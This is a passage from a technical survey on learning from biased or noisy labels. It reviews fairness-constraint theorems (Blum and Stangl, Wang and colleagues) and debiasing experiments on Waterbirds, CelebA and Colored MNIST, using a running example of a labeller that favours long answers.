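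Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, reach similar conclusions for a firm that accepts people who score above a threshold. In their model, an earlier decision-maker has recorded some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. They prove that a rule trained on those labels to satisfy equal acceptance rates or equal true-positive rates also satisfies the same constraint on the true labels. This isn't the case for rules trained to satisfy equal false-positive rates or equalized odds. They also analyse the reverse error, where unqualified members of the advantaged group are recorded as qualified, and find that a different set of constraints is still satisfied on the true labels. The running example has this reverse error, with long answers as the advantaged group.

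Satisfying the constraint does not guarantee the right decisions. The firm also calculates its expected profit from the biased labels, so it can treat the two groups equally and still set its thresholds in the wrong places.

### What if the errors depend on more than length?

The word "sample" matters in the rule above. Suppose that 125 of the 250 wrong long answers are fluent and the other 125 are clumsy, and that the labeller accepts all the fluent ones and 25 of the clumsy ones. The labeller still makes 150 mistakes, and the counts by length and recorded label don't change. But the 100 long answers recorded as wrong are now all clumsy, so they no longer represent wrong long answers in general.

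The detector that best fits these labels accepts the correct answers and the fluent wrong ones. It matches 97.5% of the recorded labels and 87.5% of the true ones. Measured against the recorded labels, its false-positive rate is 0 at both lengths, because every fluent wrong answer is labeled correct. Requiring equal false-positive rates, which worked before, therefore leaves all 125 errors in place.

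Requiring equal acceptance rates would exclude this detector, which accepts 75% of long answers and 50% of short ones, but it wouldn't single out the right one. All the correct long answers and all the fluent wrong ones have the same recorded label, so the data give no reason to reject one kind before the other. The right detector agrees with 85% of the recorded labels. A detector that accepts all the fluent wrong answers, and rejects 125 correct long ones to keep its acceptance rates equal, also agrees with 85% of the recorded labels, but its accuracy on the true labels is 75%.

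### Equal acceptance rates and real differences

Equal acceptance rates give the right answer in the running example because half of the answers are truly correct at each length. This constraint is appropriate only if the shortcut feature and the true label are independent. If the 150 disputed labels were right, it would remove a real effect.

Suppose instead that 300 of the 500 long answers are correct but only 200 of the 500 short ones, and that the labeller still accepts 60% of the wrong long answers. The right detector now accepts 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones, so it violates the constraint. Any detector that satisfies the constraint must make at least 100 mistakes, by rejecting correct long answers or accepting wrong short ones, so its accuracy is at most 90%. That limit is still above the 80% accuracy of the unconstrained detector, which accepts all 200 wrong long answers.

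When long and short answers really differ more in how often they are correct, the constraint reduces accuracy more than the labeller's errors do. If 400 of the long answers and 100 of the short ones are correct, ordinary training produces a detector with 90% accuracy, while requiring equal acceptance rates limits accuracy to 70%. Requiring equal false-positive rates recovers the right detector in both cases, because the right detector accepts no wrong answers of either length.

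In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) use causal reasoning to choose the constraint. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to a feature *Z* if changing *Z*, and whatever *Z* influences in the input, would never change the prediction. Most inputs can't be observed in both versions, so they work out which statistical independence an invariant predictor *f*(*X*) must show in ordinary data. That independence depends on how the label *Y* came about.

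In one of their examples, a film review with a star rating, the reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label comes before the input. An invariant predictor must then satisfy *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*, which is equalized odds. In another, a product review is labeled with the number of readers who voted it helpful, so the text comes first and influences the label. If the feature *Z* and the label are related through a common cause, not through data selection, an invariant predictor must satisfy *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z*, which is demographic parity. If selection created the relationship, and it is spurious in a sense they define precisely, the condition is again equalized odds.

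A labeller's verdict is more like a helpfulness vote than a star rating, because it comes after the text. This fits the running example, where requiring equal acceptance rates recovers the right detector and requiring equalized odds excludes it. But the causal model has the same limitation as the arithmetic. It implies that any part of the text that length doesn't influence is also unrelated to length. Correctness may not meet that condition, and it clearly doesn't on competition mathematics, where incorrect responses tend to be much longer.

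Veitch and colleagues warn that imposing the wrong independence condition may fail to produce invariance or may discard useful information. Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because a predictor can be independent of length across a dataset and still change its prediction for a particular answer when someone lengthens that answer.

### Blum and Stangl's recovery theorem

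The running example uses one set of numbers, but *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that an independence constraint can recover the right answer for a family of cases. The paper considers a majority group A with accurate labels and a disadvantaged group B, which makes up a share *r* of the population. A labeller records each positive member of B as negative with probability ν. A hiring manager who underrates qualified candidates from one group would produce data like this.

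The theorem has several conditions:

- Each group has its own best possible classifier, and the learner can use group membership to apply it.
- The best classifiers accept the same share of each group.
- They also have the same error rate η, which is below one half, and their errors fall at random. Together with the equal acceptance rates, this means that positives are equally common in the two groups.
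- The labeller's errors are random among the positives in B.
- There is unlimited data.

The theorem also allows for missing data. Let β₊ and β₋ be the probabilities that a positive and a negative member of B enter the dataset at all. Blum and Stangl prove that the classifier with the fewest errors on the biased data, among those with equal recorded true-positive rates, is the best classifier on the true data if

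(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

If nobody is missing, both β₊ and β₋ are 1. The lower inequality then always holds, and the upper one simplifies to

1 − 2η > 2*r*ν(1 − η)

The proof has to rule out two kinds of failure. The first is that the best classifier violates the constraint on the biased data, so the learner can't choose it. That doesn't happen here, because every recorded positive is a true positive and the labels were flipped at random. The second is that a worse classifier satisfies the constraint and fits the biased labels better. Blum and Stangl show that the only alternatives that need checking are accepting everyone and rejecting everyone, and the two inequalities ensure that the best classifier fits the biased labels better than either.

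The labeller in the running example turns negatives into positives, so the theorem must be applied with the classes swapped. Equal true-positive rates become equal false-positive rates, and the rival is a detector that accepts everything. With *r* = 0.5, ν = 0.6 and η = 0, the inequality is 1 > 0.6, so the theorem applies. The right detector matches 85% of the recorded labels, and the rival matches 65%.

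The right detector would lose if 90% of the answers were long, because the inequality would then require 1 to be greater than 1.08. Among 1,000 answers, the right detector would agree with 730 recorded labels, while a detector that accepts everything would agree with 770. Accepting everything also gives long and short answers equal acceptance rates, so demographic parity would fail too. The constraint works when treating short answers as badly as long ones adds enough disagreements with the recorded labels, and 100 short answers add too few.

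The theorem covers severe label bias, with any ν below 1, if B is at most a third of the population and the best classifier errs less than 25% of the time. Milder bias may not need a constraint. When the best classifier is perfect, ordinary training goes wrong only if the labeller flips more than half of the affected class's labels. With a 10.4% flip rate, as in Zhu's experiment, a detector trained this way would wrongly accept only long answers that were between 50% and 56% likely to be wrong. Its scores would still be too high for other long answers, which matters if someone ranks answers by score.

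### Reweighting the affected group

Blum and Stangl also analyse reweighting, which avoids the problem of a group that is too large. They give group B's recorded positives extra weight until positives make up the same share of B as of A. In the running example, with the classes swapped, this has the same effect as the equal group weights described earlier. Those weights lowered the detector's estimate for wrong long answers to 27%, which is below one half, so the detector rejects those answers. The same happens when 90% of the answers are long, because the weights depend only on proportions within each length.

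Reweighting can fail when errors cancel out. In one of Blum and Stangl's examples, a quarter of group B is truly positive, the labeller flips half of those positives, and two-thirds of the negatives are missing. A quarter of the remaining examples still have positive labels, so the two groups appear to match and reweighting changes nothing. But half the people in group B whom the best classifier would accept now have negative labels, so accepting them doesn't reduce the error in ordinary training. Equal opportunity can still recover the best classifier here if the inequalities hold.

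### How far does the theorem extend?

Sharma and Deshpande prove that, in Blum and Stangl's setting, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if and only if both inequalities hold. They also allow the best classifier's error rate to vary from one example to another instead of being the same everywhere. If the rate stays below a ceiling that is less than one half, and positives remain equally common in the two groups, the same inequalities are sufficient with the ceiling in place of η.

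The two papers differ on demographic parity. Blum and Stangl describe it as inadequate for both label bias and missing data, but their worked counterexample involves missing data. If half of each group was positive to begin with, and half the positives in group B never enter the dataset, a perfect classifier accepts one-third of the remaining members of B and half of A. Flipping labels doesn't remove anyone, so it leaves a classifier's acceptance rates unchanged. When flips are the only problem, Sharma and Deshpande's condition for demographic parity reduces to 1 − 2η > 2*r*ν(1 − η), the same as for equal opportunity. The running example is consistent with their result, since requiring either equal acceptance rates or equal false-positive rates recovers the right detector.

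Their most general result covers any data distribution and any set of classifiers, but its conditions are stricter. The best classifier must satisfy equal opportunity on the true data and be ε-robust, which roughly means that it stays the best when the label probabilities change by a proportion of up to ε. With flips alone, the other conditions reduce to *r*ν ≤ ε. For half the data and a 60% flip rate, ε would have to be at least 0.3, so the best classifier would need a wide margin over the others.

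The assumption of unlimited data also matters in practice. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated Blum and Stangl's setting with a minority group of 20% and a best classifier that was wrong 40% of the time. They deleted positive examples from the minority and then trained a logistic regression with seven parameters under equalized odds, which in theory also recovers from this kind of missing data. With 300 training examples, the trained model agreed with the best classifier on 83.7% of test cases, averaged over different amounts of deletion. Agreement rose to 94.2% with 3,000 examples and 98.2% with 30,000. When they deleted 20% or less of the minority's positives, the constrained model didn't beat an unconstrained one even with 3,000 examples.

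In a simulation where the theorem's conditions failed, the best classifier accepted 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, and the constrained model agreed with it on only 42.3% of minority cases. This happened because an imperfect classifier's true-positive rate depends on how common positives are. At a 40% error rate, the best classifier has a true-positive rate of 0.6 in the minority and about 0.86 in the majority, so it violates the constraint. A perfect classifier has a rate of 1 in both groups, which is why equal false-positive rates still worked in the examples above where correctness varied with length. They might not work for a real detector, which is imperfect.

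Akpinar and colleagues also varied label noise in the minority while keeping it at 40% in the majority. Agreement in the minority fell as the difference between the two noise rates grew. The theory predicts this for equalized odds, because Blum and Stangl show that it can't recover from one-sided label flips.

### When a constraint harms the well-labelled group

Wang and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that fairness constraints on biased labels can harm the group whose labels are accurate. In their example from the first section, group A has 100 people with accurate labels and group B has 400 people. Half of each group is truly positive, and two features identify the positives perfectly. The labeller's only mistake is to record 70% of B's negatives as positive, so B has 340 recorded positives, of which 140 are false.

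The classifier sees the two features but not the group, so it must use the same rule for both groups. Wang and colleagues present one rule as the best with equal true-positive rates. It accepts half of the true positives and half of the true negatives. Its recorded true-positive rate is 50% in both groups, and its accuracy in group A falls from 100% to 50%.

| Rule for both groups | Accuracy on recorded labels | Recorded true-positive rate, A and B | True accuracy in A |
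|---|---|---|---|
| Accept true positives only | 72% | 100%, 59% | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues' constrained rule | 50% | 50%, 50% | 50% |
| Accept everyone | 78% | 100%, 100% | 50% |

But by their own counts, accepting everyone also equalises the true-positive rates and fits the recorded labels much better. Group A's accuracy is 50% either way. Without the constraint, a single rule would also accept everyone, because group B's labels outnumber group A's. So using one rule for both groups causes the harm in this example, and the constraint merely fails to prevent it. If the classifier had group membership as an input, it could accept only true positives in A and everyone in B. That would satisfy the constraint and agree with 88% of the recorded labels. Group A's accuracy would stay at 100% and group B's at 50%.

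Wang and colleagues also prove a more general result for two groups with identical data, where one has clean labels and the other has labels flipped at random in both directions. Equal true-positive rates then produce a useless classifier, one that accepts true positives and true negatives at the same rate. The argument is short if the classifier treats the groups alike. Its true-positive rate *T* and false-positive rate *F* are then the same in each group, and by the formula above the constraint requires

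*T* = (1 − *c*)*T* + *cF*

If *c* is greater than 0, this is possible only when *T* = *F*.

They found a similar pattern in Adult, a dataset of census records often used to test fairness methods. After flipping 30% of the women's labels, they trained one classifier without a constraint and another constrained to equalize true-positive rates between men and women. The constraint reduced the gap in true-positive rates from 4.7 percentage points to 1.8. But accuracy for men, whose labels were clean, fell from 80.4% to 73.0%, and their false-positive rate rose from 46.8% to 84.3%. Accuracy for women also fell, from 91.6% to 88.3%. Because the comparison here is with an unconstrained classifier, the constraint itself caused the lower accuracy and the additional false positives.

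A third result, from Wang and colleagues, is that equalized odds can hold on the recorded labels while the true rates differ. In the running example, the detector in the bottom row of the first table has identical recorded rates for long and short answers, but it accepts all the correct long answers and only 62.5% of the correct short ones. Their formula for the size of the hidden gap predicts no gap in true-positive rates here, when the actual gap is 37.5 percentage points. The proof assumes that a prediction adds no information about the true label once the recorded label is known, and a detector that can judge the content of an answer violates that assumption.

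These findings are compatible with Blum and Stangl's theorem because the two papers apply equal opportunity to different labelling errors. Equal opportunity conditions on the examples recorded as positive. In Blum and Stangl's setting those labels are all correct, since the labeller only turns positives into negatives. Wang and colleagues' labeller turns negatives into positives, or makes both kinds of error, so some of the recorded positives are wrong.

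Requiring equal false-positive rates instead wouldn't have fixed the example with 500 people. Group B makes up 80% of the data and the flip rate is 70%, so 2*r*ν is 1.12, above the limit of 1. Accepting everyone satisfies equal false-positive rates too, and it beats the right rule by 78% to 72% on the recorded labels. At this flip rate, the constraint could work only if group B were less than about 71% of the data. Wang and colleagues propose correcting the loss using estimates of the labeller's error rates. Reweighting would also work here if someone knew that positives were equally common in both groups. The 60 recorded negatives in group B would each get a weight of about 5.7, enough to outweigh the 140 false positives.

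## What happened when researchers corrupted the labels on purpose?

With real label errors, researchers can't easily tell whether a deconfounding method worked, because nobody knows the true labels. They can instead take a dataset whose labels are nearly all correct and change some of them. They train on the changed labels and test on the originals, so test accuracy measures agreement with the truth. They also know which training labels are wrong and can check how a method treated them.

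Most of these experiments use images. A common choice is the Waterbirds dataset, whose training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*). The background matches the bird in 95% of the images. Another dataset is CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, so gender is a useful shortcut. In Colored MNIST, most images of a given handwritten digit have the same colour.

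### Why a wrong label looks like a rare example

Flipping each Waterbirds label with a probability of 10% would mislabel about 350 landbirds on land as waterbirds and leave about 50 real waterbirds on land correctly labeled. A model that has learned to rely on the background would give the recorded label a low probability in both groups, because the label contradicts the background. But about seven in eight of these images would be mislabeled.

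Label noise is a serious problem for methods that look for bias-conflicting examples among the ones a model finds hard. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the images a first model gets wrong. If that model judged every bird by its background, its mistakes on the original labels would be the 240 birds on unusual backgrounds, the images that debiasing needs. With 10% of labels flipped, it would make about 670 mistakes, and 68% of them would be mislabelled images. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues, 2023) warns that relying on a few counterexamples could exaggerate the importance of annotation errors, and cites an estimate that common vision datasets have an average error rate of 3.3%.

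Methods for cleaning noisy labels tend to make the opposite mistake. Many treat a high loss as a sign that the label is wrong, and discard the example or reduce its influence. In *Denoising after Entropy-Based Debiasing*, Ahn and Yun tested several of these methods on a version of Colored MNIST in which 1% of the images were bias-conflicting and nearly 5,000 were mislabelled. The methods removed almost all the wrong labels, but also many of the bias-conflicting images.

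Ahn and Yun then repeated the test with the bias-conflicting images weighted 50 times as heavily during training. The model learned those images well enough that the filters could remove mislabeled images and still keep the bias-conflicting ones. Nobody could do this in practice, since it requires knowing which images are bias-conflicting, but the result suggests that debiasing should come before filtering.

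### Random flips

In nearly all the experiments, researchers corrupted labels at random, regardless of the shortcut. Ahn and Yun gave random labels to 10% or 50% of the Colored MNIST images and measured accuracy on a test set where colour didn't predict the digit.

| Method | 1% bias-conflicting, 10% random labels | 5% bias-conflicting, 50% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2% | 70.1% |
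| Learning from Failure | 29.9% | 58.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.2% | 77.2% |
| Co-teaching (noise filter) | 41.9% | 76.6% |
| DivideMix (noise filter) | 20.5% | 33.7% |
| DENEB | 91.8% | 94.6% |

Learning from Failure did worse than ordinary training without debiasing. It weights each image by how badly a biased network fits the recorded label, and Ahn and Yun found that the weights of mislabelled and bias-conflicting images overlapped. Two other debiasing methods also did worse than ordinary training in both settings, but Just Train Twice still did better.

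DENEB is Ahn and Yun's own method. It first trains a deliberately biased model on the images with low loss, which are mostly correctly labelled and have the usual colour. It then calculates the entropy of that model's prediction for every image:

*H*(*x*) = −Σ_*c* *f_c*(*x*) log *f_c*(*x*)

Here *f_c*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to class *c*. Entropy is low when the model is confident and high when it spreads probability across classes. The final model trains on images sampled with probability proportional to their entropy, and a loss function for noisy labels limits the effect of the remaining errors.

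The formula weights each image by the entropy of the biased model's prediction and doesn't use the label. A mislabelled image with the usual colour therefore gets a confident prediction and a low weight, while an image with an unusual colour gets a less confident prediction and a higher weight. With two classes, a prediction of 98% to 2% has an entropy of about 0.10 and a prediction of 60% to 40% has an entropy of about 0.67, so the final model would see an image with the second prediction nearly seven times as often.

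The improvement on Colored MNIST is unusually large. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the shortcut is a type of image distortion, DENEB beat ordinary training by less than one percentage point with 10% noise and by 3.5 points with 50% noise. On two sets of real photographs, it gained about 8 and 4 points.

Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, developed a similar method called END (entropy-based debiasing). Its first model uses a noise-resistant loss, a penalty on overconfidence and an average over many snapshots of the network. The second model trains normally, with extra copies of the images for which the first model's predictions have high entropy. In a simplified linear setting with random label flips, they prove that high-entropy examples tend to be ones the shortcut can't classify, and that these examples are no more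 likely than average to be mislabelled, whereas high-loss examples are.

The older methods were unpredictable in their experiments. With 30% of labels flipped, Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 2.7% and an average accuracy of 10.7% on Waterbirds. Guessing between the two classes would average 50%, so the method had evidently learned mainly from the wrong labels. Learning from Failure was fairly stable on Waterbirds but fell from 78.8% to 8.0% on CelebA when 10% of the labels were wrong. END stayed between 77% and 85% on both datasets at every noise level.

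Just Train Twice still worked on Colored MNIST but failed here, possibly because Ahn and Yun tuned it on noisy data, whereas Oh and colleagues followed the original experimental setup. Another possible reason is that Colored MNIST has ten classes, so the wrong labels are spread over nine alternatives and don't all push the model toward the same mistake.

### Correcting the labels before debiasing

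Another approach is to repair the labels first. A neural network turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its features, and its last layer turns the embedding into a prediction. Some debiasing methods save time by retraining only the last layer. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues studied two of these, SELF and RAD, in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024). Both methods emphasise examples that a model gets wrong. Before retraining, the researchers replaced each image's label with the majority label among its nearest neighbours in the embedding. If flips are random and affect less than half the labels, most neighbours have the correct label.

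The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The studies used different setups, so the comparisons within a study are the more reliable ones.

| Method | Study | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Oh and colleagues | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Learning from Failure | Oh and colleagues | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| END | Oh and colleagues | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
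| SELF | Stromberg and colleagues | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD | Stromberg and colleagues | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Label spreading, then RAD | Stromberg and colleagues | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| Label spreading, then RAD | Jo and colleagues | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Jo and colleagues | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |

The two rows for label spreading differ because Stromberg and colleagues took their embeddings from a network trained on correct labels and added label errors only to the data for the last layer. Jo and colleagues used corrupted labels for the whole procedure, and at 30% noise the method lost 18 points. A developer whose only labels come from a faulty labeller is in the same position as Jo and colleagues, unless someone else has trained a suitable network. Stromberg and colleagues argue that embeddings should be fairly robust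 to label noise, but judging by the second row, the loss can be substantial.

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, rely more openly on accurate labels. They set aside a small target set with correct labels and known groups, and retrain the network's last layer on weighted examples. To adjust the weights, they estimate how giving each example more weight would change the loss on the target set, emphasising groups with high loss. Randomly flipping up to 40% of the labels used for retraining lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only slightly, and almost all the mislabelled minority images ended up with weights close to zero. The network's other layers had again learned from uncorrupted labels.

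### Flips in the minority groups only

Jo and colleagues also tested label errors concentrated in the minority groups. On Waterbirds, they flipped between 10% and 60% of the labels of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and left the other labels unchanged. On CelebA, they did the same to the labels of blond men.

These errors follow the shortcut. A waterbird on land gets the label its background suggests, "landbird", and a blond man gets the label his gender suggests, "not blond". The CelebA errors have the same structure as the running example with long and short answers, since the labeller misjudges one combination of feature and true label, in one direction.

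Very few errors are enough to do damage this way. Flipping the labels on 60% of the two minority groups in Waterbirds affects about 144 images, or 3% of the training set. The recorded label then matches the background in 98% of the images instead of 95%. On CelebA, the same rate affects about 830 images, or 0.5% of the total.

The table compares worst-group accuracy for label spreading followed by RAD with that of the researchers' own method, POTER.

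| Share of minority labels flipped | Waterbirds, label spreading | Waterbirds, POTER | CelebA, label spreading | CelebA, POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 77.5% | 89.0% | 76.9% | 88.0% |
| 30% | 72.6% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 84.8% | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 17.9% | 82.4% | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 84.8% |

Label spreading had reached 68.9% on Waterbirds with 30% of labels flipped at random, or about 1,440 wrong labels. Here it fell to 7.5% with a tenth as many. The method relies on a vote among neighbours, which works when errors are scattered because most of a mislabelled bird's neighbours have correct labels. When most waterbirds on land are labelled as landbirds, the vote can keep the wrong labels and overturn the correct ones.

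POTER stands for "Potentials from Optimal Transport for Empirical Reweighting". It takes a reference set from validation data, which must have correct labels and known groups. In this experiment, the Waterbirds reference set consisted of the 599 validation images of birds on unusual backgrounds. A network pretrained on other images converts all the training and reference images into embeddings. Separately for each recorded class, the method then calculates how to move the total weight of the training images onto the reference images so that the sum of the squared distances between embeddings, each multiplied by the weight moved, is as small as possible.

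The solution gives each training image *i* a number *f_i*, which measures how much the total cost would change if that image had more weight. Images that resemble the reference set have low values. Images that are unlike it, or that belong to an overrepresented type, have high ones. The weight of each image is

*w_i* = exp(−*f_i*/τ) / Σ_*j* exp(−*f_j*/τ)

where τ controls how unequal the weights are. The method rescales these weights so that the two classes count equally, caps the largest ones, and trains a single model.

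POTER should give a low weight to a waterbird on land whose label was flipped to "landbird". It compares the image with the reference images of landbirds, which are all on water, so both the bird and the background differ. A waterbird on land that kept its correct label should get a high weight, because it is close to the reference waterbirds. With the original training labels, waterbirds on land had an average weight of 10.2 and landbirds on land had 0.3. Equal weighting would give every image a weight of 1.

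POTER also did well with random label flips. At 30% noise, its worst-group accuracy was 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA. It had no real advantage on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. At the same noise level, it scored 63.1% there, while two competing methods scored 62.9% and 63.3%. Jo and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, whose main difficulty is that toxic comments are rare.

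### How much depends on the reference set?

The reference set supplies information that the corrupted labels don't contain. If 60% of waterbirds on land are recorded as landbirds, and nothing distinguishes the mislabelled ones from the rest, then a model that matches the recorded labels as well as possible will classify every waterbird on land as a landbird. POTER can avoid this because its reference set includes 133 waterbirds on land that someone has already labelled correctly.

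Jo and colleagues tested how good the reference set has to be, using the original training labels for Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 89.8% with about 60 reference images and 90.9% with all 599. It was still 82.5% after they randomly flipped 30% of the reference labels, which meant that about 60% of the reference images labeled "waterbird" showed landbirds. The method reached 89.3% without any group labels when they used the entire validation set as the reference and chose settings by average accuracy. It probably helped that the validation set splits each type of bird equally between land and water backgrounds.

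These results are encouraging, but the training labels and the reference labels were never wrong in the same direction. If the same labeller produced both sets, the reference waterbirds on land would include few of the images that the labeller tends to get wrong. Jo and colleagues also included birds on their usual backgrounds in the reference set for random flips, but left them out for minority flips. With real data, a developer might not know which kind of noise to expect.

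A simpler way to use correct validation labels is to retrain the last layer on them directly. In the comparison by Qiao and colleagues, a method of this kind reached 92.9% on Waterbirds with uncorrupted training labels, slightly above POTER's 90.9%. The validation set has 599 images in which the bird doesn't match its background, compared with only 240 in the training set. The noise experiments by Jo and colleagues don't include last-layer retraining, so it is unclear how much of POTER's robustness comes from optimal transport and how much from having correct labels for those 599 images.

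### Does label noise make a model rely more on shortcuts?

Label noise can mislead debiasing methods, and Qiao and Low (2024) argue in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that it also pushes ordinary training towards shortcuts. Their theory concerns linear classifiers with many more parameters than training examples. Such a classifier can fit every label, including the wrong ones, by using irrelevant details to memorise the exceptions.

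The researchers compare two classifiers. One uses the features that determine the true label and memorises every example whose label is wrong, while the other uses the shortcut and memorises every example whose label contradicts it. Both fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to find the solution with the smallest norm (roughly, the smallest weights), and each memorised example adds to the norm.

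Let *n* be the number of examples, γ the share in which the shortcut agrees with the true label, and η the share of labels flipped at random. The first classifier memorises η*n* examples. The second memorises the examples where the shortcut was wrong and the label wasn't flipped, plus those where the shortcut was right and the label was flipped:

*n*[(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη]

Subtracting η*n* leaves *n*(1 − γ)(1 − 2η), the number of extra examples that the shortcut classifier has to memorise. With 1,000 examples and a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, the difference is 10 examples when the labels are clean. When 25% of labels are wrong, the classifiers memorise 255 and 250 examples, so the difference is only 5. The theorem states that the shortcut classifier has the smaller norm, with high probability, if

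‖*w*_inv‖² − ‖*w*_spu‖² ≥ *n*(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)*C*

The left side measures how much more complex it is to use the true features than the shortcut, and *C* is the average complexity added by memorising an example. As noise increases, the right side shrinks, so the condition becomes easier to meet.

The same counting works for errors that follow the shortcut. Suppose a labeller flips labels only where the shortcut is wrong, and flips a share ν of those. A classifier that uses the true feature then memorises *n*(1 − γ)ν examples, and one that uses the shortcut memorises *n*(1 − γ)(1 − ν). The difference is *n*(1 − γ)(1 − 2ν), which has the same form as before. If the shortcut is wrong for 1% of examples, 25% noise now means two or three wrong labels in 1,000 instead of 250. When ν is above 50%, the labels contain fewer exceptions to the shortcut than to the true feature. At 60% on Waterbirds, a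 classifier that used only the background would have to memorise about 96 images, and one that used only the bird would have to memorise about 144.

On Colored MNIST, Qiao and Low found that the accuracy of ordinary training fell quickly as random label noise increased, while two methods that penalise differences between training environments stayed more accurate. They found no such advantage on real images. On Waterbirds with 10% noise, ordinary training and four alternatives all had worst-group accuracies between 56% and 62%, at least 23 points below their results without noise. They suggest this may be because pretrained networks need less training and so memorise less, and because real shortcuts may not be much easier to learn than the features that matter.

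*Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2022) found that deliberately adding random label noise can improve worst-group accuracy. Flipping 20% of the CelebA labels during training raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour from 53.2% to 66.9%, while average accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.8%. Adding the noise to Group DRO raised its worst-group accuracy from 77.6% to 84.0%. The noise affected the network's internal features as well as its predictions. After accounting for hair colour, the features contained less information about a person's gender.

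The two findings are compatible because the papers consider different kinds of label noise. Qiao and Low analyse wrong labels that stay the same throughout training, so a model can reduce its loss by memorising them. Seo and colleagues randomly chose which labels to flip for each new mini-batch, the small group of examples used for one training step. The same photograph might be labelled "blond" in one pass through the data and "not blond" in the next, so the model has no fixed wrong label to memorise.

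Redrawn noise may also limit how much the model gains from a shortcut. If a label is right 80% of the time, predicting it with more than 80% confidence increases the loss. Once a shortcut has brought the ordinary examples to that level, they no longer increase the model's reliance on it, and the rare examples that contradict it have more influence. Seo and colleagues instead propose that noise has an effect like averaging many models and disrupts unstable correlations more than stable ones.

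No experiment here compares fixed and redrawn flips with everything else held constant. The nearest comparison is with Oh and colleagues, who flipped 20% of the CelebA labels once and kept those flips fixed, but also used a larger network. Their worst-group accuracy under ordinary training barely changed, from 48.7% to 48.0%.

A labeller's mistakes normally don't change, since the dataset contains one label for each example. A developer could add redrawn noise, but it wouldn't correct those mistakes. In the running example, the dataset records 60% of wrong long answers as correct. Flipping 20% of all labels at random would lower that to 56%, still a majority.

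### Errors that follow the shortcut

Seven of these studies flipped labels, but only Jo and colleagues made the errors follow the shortcut. They compared just two methods under those conditions and didn't test Group DRO, Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure, END or DENEB. Success with random flips is a poor predictor of how any of these five would do when the errors follow the shortcut.

Methods that upweight hard examples might do better when only the minority groups contain errors than their record with random flips suggests. A mislabelled waterbird on land is labelled as a landbird, so a first model that relies on the background will predict that wrong label, and the example won't be upweighted. At a flip rate of 60%, the first model's mistakes would be the roughly 96 minority birds whose labels are still correct. About 22 of these are waterbirds on land, and doubling their weight would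 be enough to outweigh the 34 that are mislabelled. As with the length example earlier, this depends on the first model having learned only the shortcut.

Entropy ignores the label, so it can't favour correctly labelled examples over mislabelled ones. In the running example, the detector can't distinguish the 150 wrong long answers that the labeller accepted from the 100 that it rejected. Both groups would therefore get the same average weight, and the detector's estimate would stay at 60%. A loss function that resists noise by favouring the majority label would push the estimate higher, because here the majority label is wrong. Label spreading could cause all 250 answers to be mislabelled, if the nearest neighbours of wrong long answers are other wrong long answers.

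A method like POTER could help if someone had checked a few dozen answers carefully. But it would also need embeddings in which correct and incorrect answers are far apart. A pretrained image network is good at telling a gull from a sparrow, but it's less clear whether a text embedding separates a sound argument from one with a mistake in the last line, and none of these experiments tested that.

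The experiments also don't test decorrelation methods on labels whose errors follow the shortcut, whether the method is a penalty such as DISCO's, a bias-only model or averaging over edited copies. The affected groups made up only 5% of the images in Waterbirds and under 1% in CelebA, whereas wrong long answers make up a quarter of the running example. In every case, the researchers chose which labels to flip by group and chance alone, so a blurry photograph was no more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one.

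## What happened when real annotations were biased?

Real labelling errors can depend on group and chance, but also on a single word in a tweet or the shape of a tumour. The most direct evidence comes from toxic-language detection, where one study compared debiasing a model with changing its labels. A study of breast scans and an audit of a health-care algorithm measured the truth better but compared fewer methods.

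### Were the toxicity labels wrong?

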